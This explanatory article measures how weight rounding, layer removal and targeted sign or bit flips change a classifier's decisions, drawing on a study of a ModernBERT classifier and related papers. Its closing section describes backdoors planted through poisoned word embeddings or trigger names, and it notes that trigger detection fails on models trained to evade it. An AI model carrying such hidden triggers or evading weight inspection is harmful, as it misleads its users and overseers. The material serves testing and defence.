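Developers round weights and remove layers to make a classifier smaller or faster. Each change produces one perturbed model, so a tester doesn't need the many random draws of a noise test. But a label such as "8-bit" leaves out details that strongly affect the result, including how many weights share a scale and whether the software also rounds the values passed between layers.

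### Rounding a short row of weights

Suppose one row of a weight matrix contains 0.35, −0.12, 0.06, −0.21, 0.02 and 0.16. A simple 4-bit method stores each weight as a whole number from −7 to 7, together with one scale for the whole row:

1. Divide the largest absolute weight by 7. Here 0.35 / 7 gives a scale of 0.05, which is the distance between neighboring levels.
2. Divide each weight by the scale and round to the nearest whole number. For −0.12 the result is −2.4, so the stored number is −2.
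3. When the classifier runs, multiply the stored number by the scale. The weight −0.12 becomes −2 × 0.05 = −0.10, an error of 0.02.

The rounding error is at most half the distance between levels, or 0.025. If the row also contains a weight of 1.4, the scale rises to 0.2, and the other six weights round to only a few levels.

| Original weight | Rounded, scale 0.05 | Size of error | Rounded, scale 0.2 | Size of error |
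|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| −0.12 | −0.10 | 0.02 | −0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.06 |
| −0.21 | −0.20 | 0.01 | −0.20 | 0.01 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The typical error in these six weights rises from 7% to 26% of the typical weight, although the weights are the same. In the GPT-2 noise test, an increase of that size raised the accuracy loss on SST-2 from almost nothing to several points. If rounding errors act like random noise of the same size, one large weight can make otherwise harmless rounding damaging.

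With 8 bits, the whole numbers run from −127 to 127, so the levels are 18 times closer together than with 4 bits. Removing one bit roughly doubles the distance between levels and therefore the typical error. As long as the errors are small, the linear account predicts that the number of flips doubles too.

### How many weights share a scale

A developer can limit the damage from large weights by using more scales. There are three common choices:

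- One scale per tensor covers a whole weight matrix, which is 589,824 weights if the matrix is 768 by 768.
- One scale per channel covers the weights that produce one output value, here a row of 768.
- One scale per group covers a short stretch of a row, often 32 weights.

If 0.1% of the weights in a BERT layer were outliers, which is near the top of the usual range, and they were scattered at random, about 3% of 32-weight groups and 54% of 768-weight rows would contain at least one. A whole matrix would almost certainly contain some, and they would set the scale for all its other weights. Small groups require modest extra storage, since one 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight.

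### The November 2026 study of a decision encoder

Khan and Tiwari tested these choices in Laya, the 421-million-parameter classifier that chooses among named options. Laya uses ModernBERT-large, a newer relative of BERT with 28 layers. They fine-tuned it on 2,818 cases, including sentiment, the routing of support tickets and hardware faults. They then changed its weights in more than a hundred ways and compared each version's decisions with those of the original 32-bit model on three groups of items:

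- 1,221 familiar items, which are new texts with the same kinds of questions and options as the training cases
- 273 items from an HR task with 12 options that did not appear in training
- 800 unfamiliar items from four public benchmarks of science questions, general knowledge and sentence completion.

Rerunning the original model with other batch sizes and in reverse order changed none of the 2,294 decisions, so the noise floor on the test machine was zero.

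A language model wrote and labeled the texts in the first two groups, and a second model agreed with 94% to 99% of the labels, depending on the set. Wrong labels would affect the accuracy figures but not the flip rates, which depend only on the answers of the original and altered models. The texts are the greater concern, because real customer messages may be longer and less clear. Khan and Tiwari chose which versions to recommend after seeing the results on these items, so those versions may do slightly worse on new data.

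The table shows how many decisions flipped on the 1,494 synthetic items when they rounded the weights of the 28 layers.

| Bits | One scale per tensor | One scale per channel | One scale per 32 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.4% | 0.5% | 1% or less |
| 6 | 12.8% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 75.6% | 9.6% | 5.5% |

At 4 bits, the number of weights that share a scale affects the flip rate more than the number of bits does. Accuracy fell from 87% to 25% with one scale per tensor, but only to 86% with one scale per small group of weights. Replacing per-channel scales with groups of 32 increased the stored size from 313 to 333 MiB, compared with 804 MiB for the 16-bit file. Generative models show a similar pattern. In *Calibration and Transformation-Free Weight-Only LLMs Quantization via Dynamic Grouping* (2025), every rounding method failed badly with 4 bits and one scale per tensor, and simple rounding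 to the nearest level failed badly even at 5 bits.

With groups of 32, Laya's flips nearly doubled for each bit removed, from 23 at 6 bits to 43 at 5 and 82 at 4, as the linear account predicts. With per-channel scales, flips rose from 7 at 8 bits to 144 at 4 bits. This 21-fold increase is close to the 18-fold increase in the distance between levels.

Some weights were more sensitive to rounding than others. Khan and Tiwari rounded one type of matrix at a time to 4 bits with per-channel scales. Rounding the query, key and value matrices caused the most flips (6.8%). Rounding the matrices that widen the vectors in the feed-forward steps caused only 3.7% to flip, although these matrices hold far more weights. Rahman and Qian found the same order with simulated analog noise. The flip rate was 4.3% for the token embeddings and zero for the small output layers. A developer could therefore keep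 the sensitive matrices at higher precision.

### Familiar and unfamiliar items

All the changes in the table below caused more flips on the unfamiliar benchmark questions than on the familiar items.

| Change | Stored size | Familiar items | New HR options | Unfamiliar items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit bf16 | 804 MiB | 0.2% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| 8-bit, per channel | 477 MiB | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.4% |
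| 6-bit, groups of 32 | 415 MiB | 1.3% | 2.6% | 5.9% |
| 4-bit, groups of 32 | 333 MiB | 4.3% | 10.6% | 21.4% |
| 4-bit, per channel | 313 MiB | 8.9% | 12.8% | 36.5% |
| Top 4 layers removed | 710 MiB | 0.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| Top 6 layers removed | 663 MiB | 0.9% | 0.0% | 9.1% |
| Top 8 layers removed | 617 MiB | 2.5% | 2.2% | 24.2% |

The main reason is that the original model's margins were much smaller on the unfamiliar questions. Its median margin was 5.7 on familiar questions and 0.7 on unfamiliar ones, and margins fell below 1 on 4% of familiar questions and 59% of unfamiliar ones.

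The flip-rate shortcut predicts flip rates of the right order of magnitude. On the synthetic items, 8-bit rounding moved the margins with a standard deviation of 0.14. If 59% of the unfamiliar margins are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shortcut predicts 0.4 × 0.59 × 0.14 = 3.3% flips, and the observed rate was 3.4%. For 6-bit rounding, where the standard deviation was 0.43, it predicts 10%, but the observed rate was 5.9%, so the close match at 8 bits may be partly luck. Noise measured on one kind of text may not be exactly the same on another.

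The unfamiliar questions are a severe test because the original model answered only 37% of them correctly, against 25% for guessing, and the options were labelled only A to D. Since the model was often wrong to begin with, many of the flips did not affect accuracy. Of the 171 decisions that 4-bit grouped rounding changed, 52 went from right to wrong, 48 went from wrong to right, and 71 went from one wrong answer to another. A sentiment classifier will usually be more accurate than this on a new kind of review, but its margins may still be smaller, and its flip rate higher, than on the test set.

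The choice of 16-bit format also mattered more on unfamiliar items. Because fp16 keeps 11 significant binary digits and bf16 keeps only 8, bf16's rounding error is about eight times larger. On the 800 benchmark questions, fp16 flipped one decision and bf16 flipped 18. Many developers treat a bf16 model as the original, so a tester should report which format the reference model uses.

### Rounding the values between layers

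In the tests above, Khan and Tiwari rounded only the weights. They also tested dynamic int8, a method in the PyTorch software library that stores weights in 8 bits and rounds each layer's inputs to 8 bits while the model runs. The processor can then multiply whole numbers, which is faster on many machines.

Dynamic int8 quantization with per-channel weight scales flipped 450 of the 1,494 synthetic decisions (30%) and lowered accuracy from 87.3% to 67.5%. Using one scale per tensor also flipped 30%, so per-channel scales gave no protection. Rounding the same kinds of weights to 8 bits without rounding the inputs flipped only 0.5%.

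Nearly all the damage came from rounding the matrices that narrow the vector at the end of each feed-forward step. When Khan and Tiwari kept these matrices in full precision, the flip rate fell to 2.9% and the stored size rose from 452 to 524 MiB. Keeping the attention matrices in full precision instead left the flip rate at 29%.

The cause is probably the same problem as in the short row of weights, but in the inputs to this matrix. In ModernBERT, the input is the product of two vectors, and multiplying two large entries gives a very large one. A few such entries would coarsen the scale for all the others. Khan and Tiwari did not inspect the inputs, so this is a hypothesis, but their result with the matrix left in full precision supports it.

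The effect of rounding varies greatly between classifiers. Kasa and colleagues moved classifiers from 32-bit numbers on a GPU to 8-bit integers on a CPU. On average over their five datasets, this changed about 0.3% of the labels from BERT classifiers and 5.6% of the labels from GPT-2 classifiers that compare the probability of the whole text under each label. For the worst of these GPT-2 classifiers, 39% of the labels changed. The BERT figure may not hold for newer networks, because none of these classifiers was pretrained and BERT's feed-forward step does not multiply two vectors in this way.

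Khan and Tiwari did not test the nine 8-bit copies of Laya on Hugging Face, which may use other rounding methods. Anyone who plans to use one of these copies should test that exact file, in the software they will use, by comparing its decisions with the original's.

### Removing layers

Each transformer layer adds its results to the vectors it receives, so the vectors keep the same format throughout the stack and the output layers can use them from an earlier layer. When the top six layers of Laya are removed, the vectors from layer 22 go straight to the output layers. Removing layers also saves computing time, which rounding alone may not. With eight layers removed, the encoder needs 71% of the original arithmetic.

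The effect of removing layers depends on their position. Removing the top six flipped 0.9% of familiar decisions, while removing only the first layer flipped 70% of the synthetic ones. Removing four middle layers flipped 38%. Later layers are trained on the output of earlier ones, so changing an early layer gives every later layer inputs it was not trained to handle. When Khan and Tiwari rounded the weights of one layer at a time to 3 bits, the most sensitive layers were also early ones, among the first eight.

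They also tried a search that removed, at each step, the layer whose absence changed the probabilities least on 240 training cases. Removing eight layers this way flipped 10.9% of synthetic decisions, compared with 2.4% for removing the top eight. The search probably did worse because it chose layers to preserve the probabilities, which can change a great deal when layers are removed without changing the labels.

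Removing the top 10 of Laya's 28 layers flipped 5.1% of decisions on synthetic items, but removing the top 12 flipped 41%. The number of layers that can be removed without flipping many decisions also differs between models. Khan and Tiwari repeated the tests on two more copies of Laya, fine-tuned with different random seeds, and on a similar classifier built on mmBERT-base, which has 22 layers. The extra copies gave nearly the same results as the first. On all 2,294 items, 4-bit grouped rounding flipped 11.0% of decisions in Laya and 13.2% in the mmBERT classifier, while removing six layers flipped 3.7% in Laya and 21.4% in the mmBERT classifier. Rounding results may therefore carry over to a related model better than layer-removal results do, but this compares only two architectures.

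Removing smaller parts from every layer did more harm. Cutting a tenth of the units in each feed-forward block flipped 18% of decisions on synthetic examples, and removing 2 of the 16 attention heads in each layer flipped 11%. Setting the smallest 10% of the encoder's weights to zero flipped 2.8%, but zeroing individual weights does not make the model run faster on ordinary hardware.

If the only aim is to save storage, rounding Laya's weights is better than removing layers. Among versions of at most 600 MiB, the best rounded version flipped 1.5% of the 2,294 decisions, while the best version with layers removed flipped 11.9%.

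### Training the shortened model

Further training can repair a model that has lost too many layers. Khan and Tiwari trained shortened copies of Laya for two passes over the original training cases, either to reproduce the full model's probabilities, a method called distillation, or to predict the stored labels.

| Layers removed | Further training | Flips, familiar | Flips, unfamiliar | Accuracy, familiar |
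|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | 2.5% | 24.2% | 87.6% |
| 8 | distillation | 5.8% | 23.9% | 88.5% |
| 8 | labels | 7.0% | 24.8% | 89.6% |
| 12 | none | 44.0% | 62.5% | 54.6% |
| 12 | distillation | 8.6% | 45.0% | 87.4% |
| 12 | labels | 9.7% | 44.4% | 88.1% |

Training greatly improved the copy without 12 layers on familiar items but helped much less on unfamiliar ones. Training the copy without eight layers made it more accurate, but its answers matched the original model's less often. A company that needs the same answers as before would be better off not training that copy, while one that only needs correct answers might prefer to train it. Each version was trained only once, so small differences between training by distillation and training on labels may be due to chance.

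### Repairing the probabilities with one temperature

Removing layers changed Laya's probabilities well before it changed many decisions. With six layers removed, the expected calibration error on the synthetic items rose from 5.9% to 39.2%. With seven removed, the average probability of the chosen option fell from 92% to 35%, although accuracy was still 87%. A system that sends texts to a person when this probability is below 90% would then send nearly all of them.

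The remedy is to divide every logit by the same positive number, called the temperature, before applying the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T),

where *zᵢ* is the logit of option *i* and *T* is the temperature. A temperature below 1 spreads the logits further apart and makes the probabilities more extreme. For the model with six layers removed, the fitted temperature was 0.24. For two options with a margin of 0.5, the higher probability would be 0.62. Dividing by 0.24 turns the margin into 2.08 and the probability into 0.89. The option with the largest logit still has the largest logit after the division, so no label can flip.

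Khan and Tiwari fitted the temperature both with and without correct labels. Without labels, they used only texts and the original model, and chose the temperature that minimized the KL divergence between the shortened model's probabilities and the original's. They always fitted the temperature on some of the synthetic sets and tested it on another.

| Layers removed | Calibration error before | After fitting with labels | After fitting to the original model |
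|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5.9% | – | – |
| 4 | 6.2% | 5.6% | 4.3% |
| 6 | 39.2% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 8 | 55.5% | 2.5% | 3.6% |
| 10 | 59.6% | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| 12 | 34.8% | 28.4% | 28.4% |

With up to ten layers removed, a single temperature, which could be fitted without labels, repaired almost all the damage. It could not do so with 12 layers removed, because the predicted classes had become wrong and a temperature cannot change them.

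The repair is also less reliable on new kinds of data. On the HR items, which have new options, the model without six layers still had an error of 14.8% after fitting with labels from the other sets and 7.1% after fitting to the original, whose own error was 7.5%. On the benchmark questions, the repair raised the shortened model's error from 7.5% to 9.0% or 11.3%, depending on the fitting method. The original was overconfident there, with an average probability of 57%, an accuracy of 37% and an error of 20.0%, so the shortened model's lower probabilities happened to be closer to the actual accuracy. A tester should therefore fit the temperature on texts like those the classifier will handle in use, and check it on labeled examples of them.

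This repair was hardly necessary for models with rounded weights. With weights rounded to 4 bits in groups of 32, the calibration error changed by less than half a point, which is within the range expected by chance.

### Why total variation fails for removed layers

Khan and Tiwari also tested whether the flip rate matches total variation, as Felicio had found in generative models. For rounded versions of Laya, the flip rate on familiar items was 0.81 to 1.08 times the average total variation, with a median ratio of 0.92. For versions with layers removed, the median ratio was only 0.07. Removing the top eight layers gave a total variation of 61% on the synthetic items but flipped 2.4% of the decisions.

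The margins show why. Khan and Tiwari fitted a straight line that uses each margin before the change to predict the margin after it. The standard deviation in the table measures the scatter around that line.

| Change | Slope | Constant | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, per channel | 1.00 | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| 6-bit, groups of 32 | 0.99 | +0.04 | 0.43 |
| 4-bit, groups of 32 | 1.01 | −0.43 | 1.30 |
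| 3-bit, groups of 32 | 0.95 | −1.23 | 2.47 |
| Top 4 layers removed | 1.00 | −1.31 | 0.94 |
| Top 8 layers removed | 0.11 | −0.18 | 0.21 |

Rounding added scatter to the margins and, at 3 and 4 bits, lowered them somewhat. Scatter changes the probabilities and pushes small margins below zero, so total variation and label flips increase together. Removing eight layers instead shrank the margins to about a ninth of their size. By the fitted line, a margin of 5.7 becomes about 0.45, which lowers the probability sharply without changing the label. The fitted temperature for this model was 0.09, which multiplies the margins by about 11 and roughly undoes the shrinkage.

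Unlike Laya, the reward models discussed earlier lost part of their margins to rounding. Layer removal also affected Felicio's generative models differently, causing only about 6% fewer flips than other changes with the same KL divergence. The choice of layers may explain this difference. Felicio followed a method that removes the layers that change the internal vectors least, while Khan and Tiwari removed the last layers, which seem largely to make the probabilities more extreme.

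The ratio of flips to total variation for rounding rose to 1.83 on the unfamiliar questions. Small margins probably explain this too. With two options and margins spread evenly between 0 and 1, small random shifts should produce about 2.2 flips per unit of total variation.

The original margin helped identify which decisions would flip in every case. Under 4-bit grouped rounding, an item that flipped had a smaller margin than one that did not in about 91% of comparisons, nearly the same as in the reward models. The figure was also 91% when eight layers were removed, but the fitted line predicted that 11.6% of the decisions would flip, nearly five times the observed 2.4%. For layer removal, a tester can use margins to find the decisions most at risk, but has to count the flips to know how many there are.

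### Rounded sentiment classifiers

Few researchers have counted how many predictions flip on sentiment data. Xu and colleagues did so on the SST-2 test set for a BERT-base classifier that scored 92.0%. Khan and Tiwari's synthetic test items included 106 sentiment texts with three options, on which the original Laya scored 95.3%.

| Classifier and change | Data | Change in accuracy | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
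| BERT-base, 8 bits after training | SST-2 | −1.9 points | 8.7% |
| BERT-base, trained to work at 8 bits | SST-2 | −0.6 points | 8.2% |
| BERT-base, some attention heads removed | SST-2 | −1.6 points | 10.5% |
| BERT with six layers, trained to imitate the original | SST-2 | −0.5 points | 6.2% |
| Laya, 8-bit or 6-bit weights | 106 synthetic texts | 0.0 points | 0.0% |
| Laya, 4-bit weights in groups of 32 | 106 synthetic texts | 0.0 points | 1.9% |
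| Laya, top 4 layers removed | 106 synthetic texts | 0.0 points | 0.0% |
| Laya, top 7 layers removed | 106 synthetic texts | +0.9 points | 0.9% |

Rounding the BERT model's weights after training changed its predictions from right to wrong for about 5.3% of the sentences and from wrong to right for 3.4%, as calculated from the change in accuracy and the flip rate. The flip rate was more than four times the loss in accuracy.

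This model flipped far more labels than Laya did with 8-bit weights, perhaps because the method differed. Xu and colleagues measured a 1.8-fold speed-up on an ordinary processor, which suggests that the software calculated with whole numbers and therefore rounded the layers' inputs too. The BERT model that they trained to work at 8 bits started from pretrained BERT rather than from the fine-tuned classifier, so its 8.2% includes disagreement that two separately trained classifiers would show even without rounding.

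The figures for Laya come from very few texts. Two flips in 106 labels give a rate of 1.9%, and even with no flips the true rate could be as high as 2.8% at 95% confidence. The texts are also synthetic and resemble Laya's training cases, so the test conditions are favorable. In a combined test, Khan and Tiwari removed six layers, rounded the remaining weights to 6 bits and cut the vocabulary to the 5,000 most frequent tokens. Nine of the 106 labels flipped. The smaller vocabulary probably caused most of these flips, since on its own it flipped 9.2% of all the synthetic decisions.

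Xu and colleagues also attacked their SST-2 classifiers by replacing words. Accuracy under attack was 7.5% for the original model and 26.5% for the model rounded after training. The rounded model was therefore more robust to this attack, even though it disagreed with the original on one sentence in eleven.

### Rounded generative models on sentiment

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report how many predicted labels on sentiment reviews change when a generative model's weights are rounded. The available figures are for accuracy and average probability.

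Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, asked five generative models with about 3 to 7 billion parameters to classify IMDB reviews with a single token. On this and four other tasks, the 4-bit and 8-bit versions usually lost 1% to 4% in accuracy. The main exception on IMDB was Phi-2, which lost 17% at 8 bits. If that figure is in percentage points, at least 17% of its answers changed. The 8-bit version may have done worse than the 4-bit one because the 8-bit method rounds the values between layers as well as the weights, while the 4-bit method rounds only the weights. The 8-bit version may also have sometimes produced a token that was neither label.

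Rounding can also change the average probability of the chosen answer, which fell by 6% on the same reviews in the 4-bit version of Qwen-7B. Singh and Sajjad found that rounding improved calibration in some models and worsened it in others.

For newer models, *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* gives accuracy on 2,210 sentences from SST-5, the five-level sentiment task. Before their weights were rounded, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 58.1% and the 27-billion-parameter model scored 57.7%.

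| Rounding | Change, 9 billion parameters | Change, 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit Q8_0 | +0.32 points | −0.05 points |
| 8-bit FP8 | −0.14 points | +0.41 points |
| 4-bit Q4_K_M | −0.45 points | +0.68 points |
| 4-bit NVFP4 | −1.27 points | 0.00 points |

Only the loss of 1.27 points is clearly larger than chance (95% interval 0.23 to 2.40). But small changes in accuracy can hide many flips, as they did for the same models over all 12 tasks. On questions answered on a scale, the 4-bit versions also moved answers toward the middle by 0.01 to 0.13 of a step, which on a five-level sentiment scale is a small shift toward "neutral".

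The same experiments give some reason to test long reviews separately. Blagojevich and Sunderland found that, for the smaller model, the longest quarter of inputs had a higher flip rate than the shortest quarter. The difference was 0.35 points with FP8 and about 1.2 points with each 4-bit format. The inputs came from many tasks, so their subject and difficulty may account for part of the difference.

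The closest evidence on how rounding affects a generative model's choice between two words comes from questions about pictures. In *Before the Flip*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of LLaVA, a model with about 7 billion parameters, and asked it 9,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture contained a truck. The 4-bit version changed 265 answers, or 2.9%, while its accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of the 8-bit version's. The gap between the scores for "yes" and "no" also shifted on questions where the answer stayed the same.

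## Changes to a few influential weights

Random noise and rounding change almost every weight slightly. A memory fault or a deliberate edit may change only a few of BERT-base's 110 million weights. The effect then depends on which weights change, because most have almost no influence on the predicted labels but a few can ruin the classifier.

### Why some weights matter more

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which is the average penalty for wrong or uncertain predictions. By the end of training, the loss is near a minimum, where its slope along each weight is close to zero. The cost of a change then comes mainly from the curvature. If *H* is the curvature along one weight, changing that weight by Δθ raises the loss by about ½H(Δθ)². Reversing the sign of a weight θ changes it by −2θ, so the loss rises by about

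½H(−2θ)² = 2θ²H.

*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) derives this formula from an approximation of the loss that researchers have long used for pruning. Setting the weight to zero raises the loss by ½θ²H, a quarter as much as reversing its sign. If two weights have the same curvature and one is ten times larger, reversing the sign of the larger one raises the loss 100 times as much.

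Curvature also varies between weights. For a two-label classifier, *H* is roughly the average of p(1 − p)g² over the texts, where *p* is the probability of either label and *g* is the slope of the margin along that weight. A weight has high curvature if it strongly affects the margin on texts with uncertain labels. A weight that the network always multiplies by values near zero has little curvature and hardly matters, even if it is large.

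The formula ignores interactions between weights and assumes a small change. Reversing a large weight is a large change, so the formula is better at ranking weights than at predicting the damage.

### Outlier dimensions in BERT

*BERT Busters* gave early evidence that some weights matter much more than others. BERT-base has two outlier dimensions, which are positions in its vectors with unusual normalization weights. Disabling one of them means setting two weights to zero in each of the twelve layers. The table shows the effect on a sentiment classifier that originally scored 92.5% on SST-2.

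| Dimensions disabled | Weights set to zero | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First outlier, after fine-tuning | 24 | −0.6 points |
| Second outlier, after fine-tuning | 24 | −3.4 points |
| Both outliers, after fine-tuning | 48 | −20.8 points |
| Random pair, after fine-tuning (average of 1,000) | 48 | +0.1 points |
| Both outliers, before fine-tuning | 48 | −1.7 points |

Disabling both outlier dimensions reduced performance by five times the sum of the losses from disabling each one alone. The curvature formula leaves out this interaction. The loss was small when the researchers disabled the dimensions before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can evidently adjust the other weights to compensate. This adjustment can't happen if the damage comes after fine-tuning.

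Outlier dimensions can also carry much of the information about sentiment. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, fine-tuned eight models on SST-2 and then tried to classify each sentence using only its value in the dimension that varied most. Accuracy with GPT-2 was 91.69%, close to the full model's 91.77%. It was 77.58% with BERT, against 91.86% for the full model, and only 54.39% with DistilBERT, against 90.14%. Damage to one dimension could therefore be much more serious in some classifiers than in others.

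### Single weights in generative models

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that removing a single "super weight" from some generative models could destroy their ability to write text and reduce their accuracy on test questions to the level of guessing (*The Super Weight in Large Language Models*). Apple's summary of that work, *The Super Weight*, explains that this weight produces a very large value that later layers carry along unchanged, whatever the prompt. The value makes common words such as "the" less likely, and without it the model predicts them far too often. Removing thousands of other outlier weights, including some larger than the super weight, did little harm.

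Later research confirmed the effect but showed that a weight's size is a poor guide to its influence. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) removed known super weights from five models, and text prediction collapsed in all of them. In five other models, they removed the largest weights instead and measured no effect. These models may still have super weights that are not among their largest.

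The damage can be less severe when a model only has to choose between given answers. Removing the super weights from OLMo-7B raised its perplexity (the exponential of its average prediction loss) about 4,400-fold, but its accuracy on four-option science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. The smaller OLMo-1B's accuracy fell to 27.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A prompted sentiment classifier that compares the logits of two words might likewise keep some of its accuracy even when the model can no longer generate useful text.

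Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, studied neurons, the individual values that a layer computes. Silencing a neuron is equivalent to setting all the weights that produce it to zero, so it changes far more than one weight. Silencing three neurons was enough to make one 72-billion-parameter model collapse, and the damage appeared suddenly. When the researchers asked a 70-billion-parameter model for the capital of France, the probability of "Paris" was 0.74 with one critical neuron silenced, 0.46 with two and 0.000005 with three. A classifier that still works after one fault may therefore be close to failing at the next.

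The number of critical neurons varied between models and was 28 in one 32-billion-parameter model. Models also differed in *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). Removing one position from the internal vectors made LLaDA-8B repeat the same tokens endlessly, but removing the corresponding position from Llama-3.1-8B caused only a minor loss.

### Sign, exponent and fraction bits

A computer stores each weight as a row of bits. In the usual 32-bit format, one bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent and 23 give the fraction. The stored value is

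(−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + f / 2²³),

where *s* is the sign bit and *e* and *f* are the whole numbers in the exponent and fraction bits. The 16-bit format fp16 has five exponent bits and ten fraction bits, while bf16 has eight and seven.

*SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) illustrates the difference with a weight of 0.5 in fp16. The table includes three of the paper's cases and two more in the same format.

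| Bit that changes | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 32,768 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.500488 |

Changing a fraction bit alters an ordinary weight by less than a factor of two, and most fraction bits change it very little. Changing the highest exponent bit is far more dangerous. This bit is zero in every weight with magnitude below 2, which includes nearly all the weights in a typical network. Setting it to one multiplies such a weight by 65,536 in fp16 and by about 10³⁸ in bf16 or the 32-bit format, or produces an invalid number.

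Integer formats limit how far a bit error can move a weight. An 8-bit integer usually runs from −128 to 127, and its highest bit is worth −128, so flipping that bit changes a stored 5 to −123. The weight moves by 128 times the distance between levels, which is a large change but stays within the format's range. If one large weight has stretched the scale, the levels are farther apart and the error is larger.

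### Chosen and random bit errors

Galil and colleagues reversed the signs of up to ten chosen weights in classifiers based on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. They report the relative loss of accuracy (the drop divided by the original accuracy), averaged over one to ten reversals. The last column in the table converts this to an average accuracy.

| SST-2 classifier | Original accuracy | Mean relative loss | Implied accuracy |
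|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 93.16% | 82.43% | 16.4% |
| DistilBERT | 91.21% | 83.07% | 15.4% |
| RoBERTa | 94.34% | 77.44% | 21.3% |

They don't give results for random sign changes in these classifiers, but they do for three generative models, which they tested on 50 mathematics problems. Reversing the signs of two chosen weights reduced Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy from 78% to 0%, while reversing 27 at random reduced it to 70%. After 100 random reversals, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 86% to 80% and Nemotron Nano's from 94% to 92%. The largest of these drops from random reversals was only four problems.

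Changing the highest exponent bit of one randomly chosen weight reduced Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy to 6%. Ordinary memory faults will sometimes change this bit, since it is one of the 16 in a 16-bit weight. A test that only reverses the signs of random weights would therefore greatly overstate the model's robustness.

The effects of single-bit errors vary widely even when researchers choose the bits. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, used five methods, each of which selected 64 bits in each of three generative models. With one method, 62 of the 64 bits each cut Mistral-7B's accuracy by at least half when flipped. The same method found no bit in Gemma-2-2B that reduced accuracy by a tenth or more, and only one of the other four methods found any.

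### An SST-2 accuracy below 50%

The implied accuracy of 16% for BERT is puzzling, because a classifier that gave every sentence the same label would still score about 50% on SST-2, a relative loss of at most 47%. Galil and colleagues probably tested a subset of the sentences, since the original accuracies match whole numbers of correct answers out of 512 (93.16% is 477 of 512) but not out of the full 872. An unusual subset is unlikely to explain the low accuracy, though, because a constant label would score 16% only if 84% of the subset had the other label.

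Inverted labels are one possible explanation. A two-label classifier that is wrong 84% of the time still distinguishes positive from negative reviews, since swapping its answers would give 84% accuracy. Reversing the sign of a weight that strongly influences the sentiment prediction could invert the labels. But the implied accuracy is also below the one-label score for all three models on QNLI and MRPC, and the labels seem unlikely to invert in every case.

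Invalid outputs counted as errors could also push accuracy below 50%. This probably happened in the tests by Guo and colleagues, where one chosen bit error reduced the SST-2 accuracy of seven generative models from between 83% and 96% to 0%. They used 100 examples and counted any output that didn't exactly match the correct label as wrong. A BERT classifier, however, has only two possible outputs and normally picks one even when badly damaged. Reversing a sign also doesn't change a weight's magnitude, so it is less likely than an exponent error to produce an invalid number.

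A third possibility is that the reported loss does not follow the paper's definition. If it were measured as a share of the accuracy above 50%, for example, BERT's figure would mean an accuracy of 57.6%, which is plausible for a badly damaged classifier. If BERT's accuracy did fall to 16%, at least 77% of its predictions changed. Galil and colleagues do not explain the low scores or report how often each label appeared. Their results are good evidence that reversing a few signs can severely damage a sentiment classifier, but the implied accuracies may not be reliable.

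Experiments by Wang, Larson and colleagues show that the measured damage depends heavily on the scoring rule. For 60 of the 64 bits that one method selected in Llama-2-7B, the model's preferred output after flipping the bit was not one of the four answer letters on at least 90% of questions. Yet in most of these cases accuracy fell by less than half, from 47% to about the 25% expected from guessing, probably because the scoring compared only the four letters. An exact-match test would have scored the same models near zero.

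They also counted how often each model gave its most common answer. At least 14 of the bits that another method selected in Llama-2-7B, when flipped, made the model give the same answer to more than half of the questions, but it lost less than a tenth of its accuracy.

### Edits that affect one word

A deliberate edit can leave a classifier working normally on almost all texts. *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings* (Yang, Li et al., 2021) showed that changing the embedding vector of one word in a BERT classifier can make it give a chosen sentiment label to texts that contain the word. The vector makes up less than 0.001% of the model's weights. BERT uses the vector only when the word appears in a text, so all other texts get exactly the same logits as before.

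Training can hide a similar rule in a model. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020), a sentiment classifier learned to label film reviews as positive if they contained a particular person's name. It matched a normal classifier's 91% accuracy on IMDB because few test reviews contained the name. The rule worked on 98% of the texts designed to trigger it.

A flip test on ordinary reviews is likely to miss such a change. If the chosen word appears in one review in 10,000, the chance that at least one of 872 test reviews contains it is about 8%. Even then, the label may not flip, because the review may already have the label that the edit produces. If no test review contains the word, the flip rate and total variation for the one-word edit are both exactly zero.

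A larger test set helps only a little. With 3,000 reviews, the chance that any of them contains the word is still only 26%. Even if no labels flip, the resulting limit on the flip rate does not apply to an attacker's reviews, because someone who knows the word can put it in every review they write. The flip rate on those reviews could be very high.

Comparing the weights with those of a trusted original is a better check. If someone has edited only one embedding vector, the comparison shows the difference immediately. Fine-tuning is harder to check because it can change every weight. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compared fine-tuned generative models with their original and with several clean fine-tuned copies. In all 14 ordinary cases, the top-ranked token in the vocabulary was part of the hidden trigger phrase. However, these were small models trained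 on an artificial task, and the method found nothing when the models had been trained to evade it, so a clean result doesn't prove that a model is safe.

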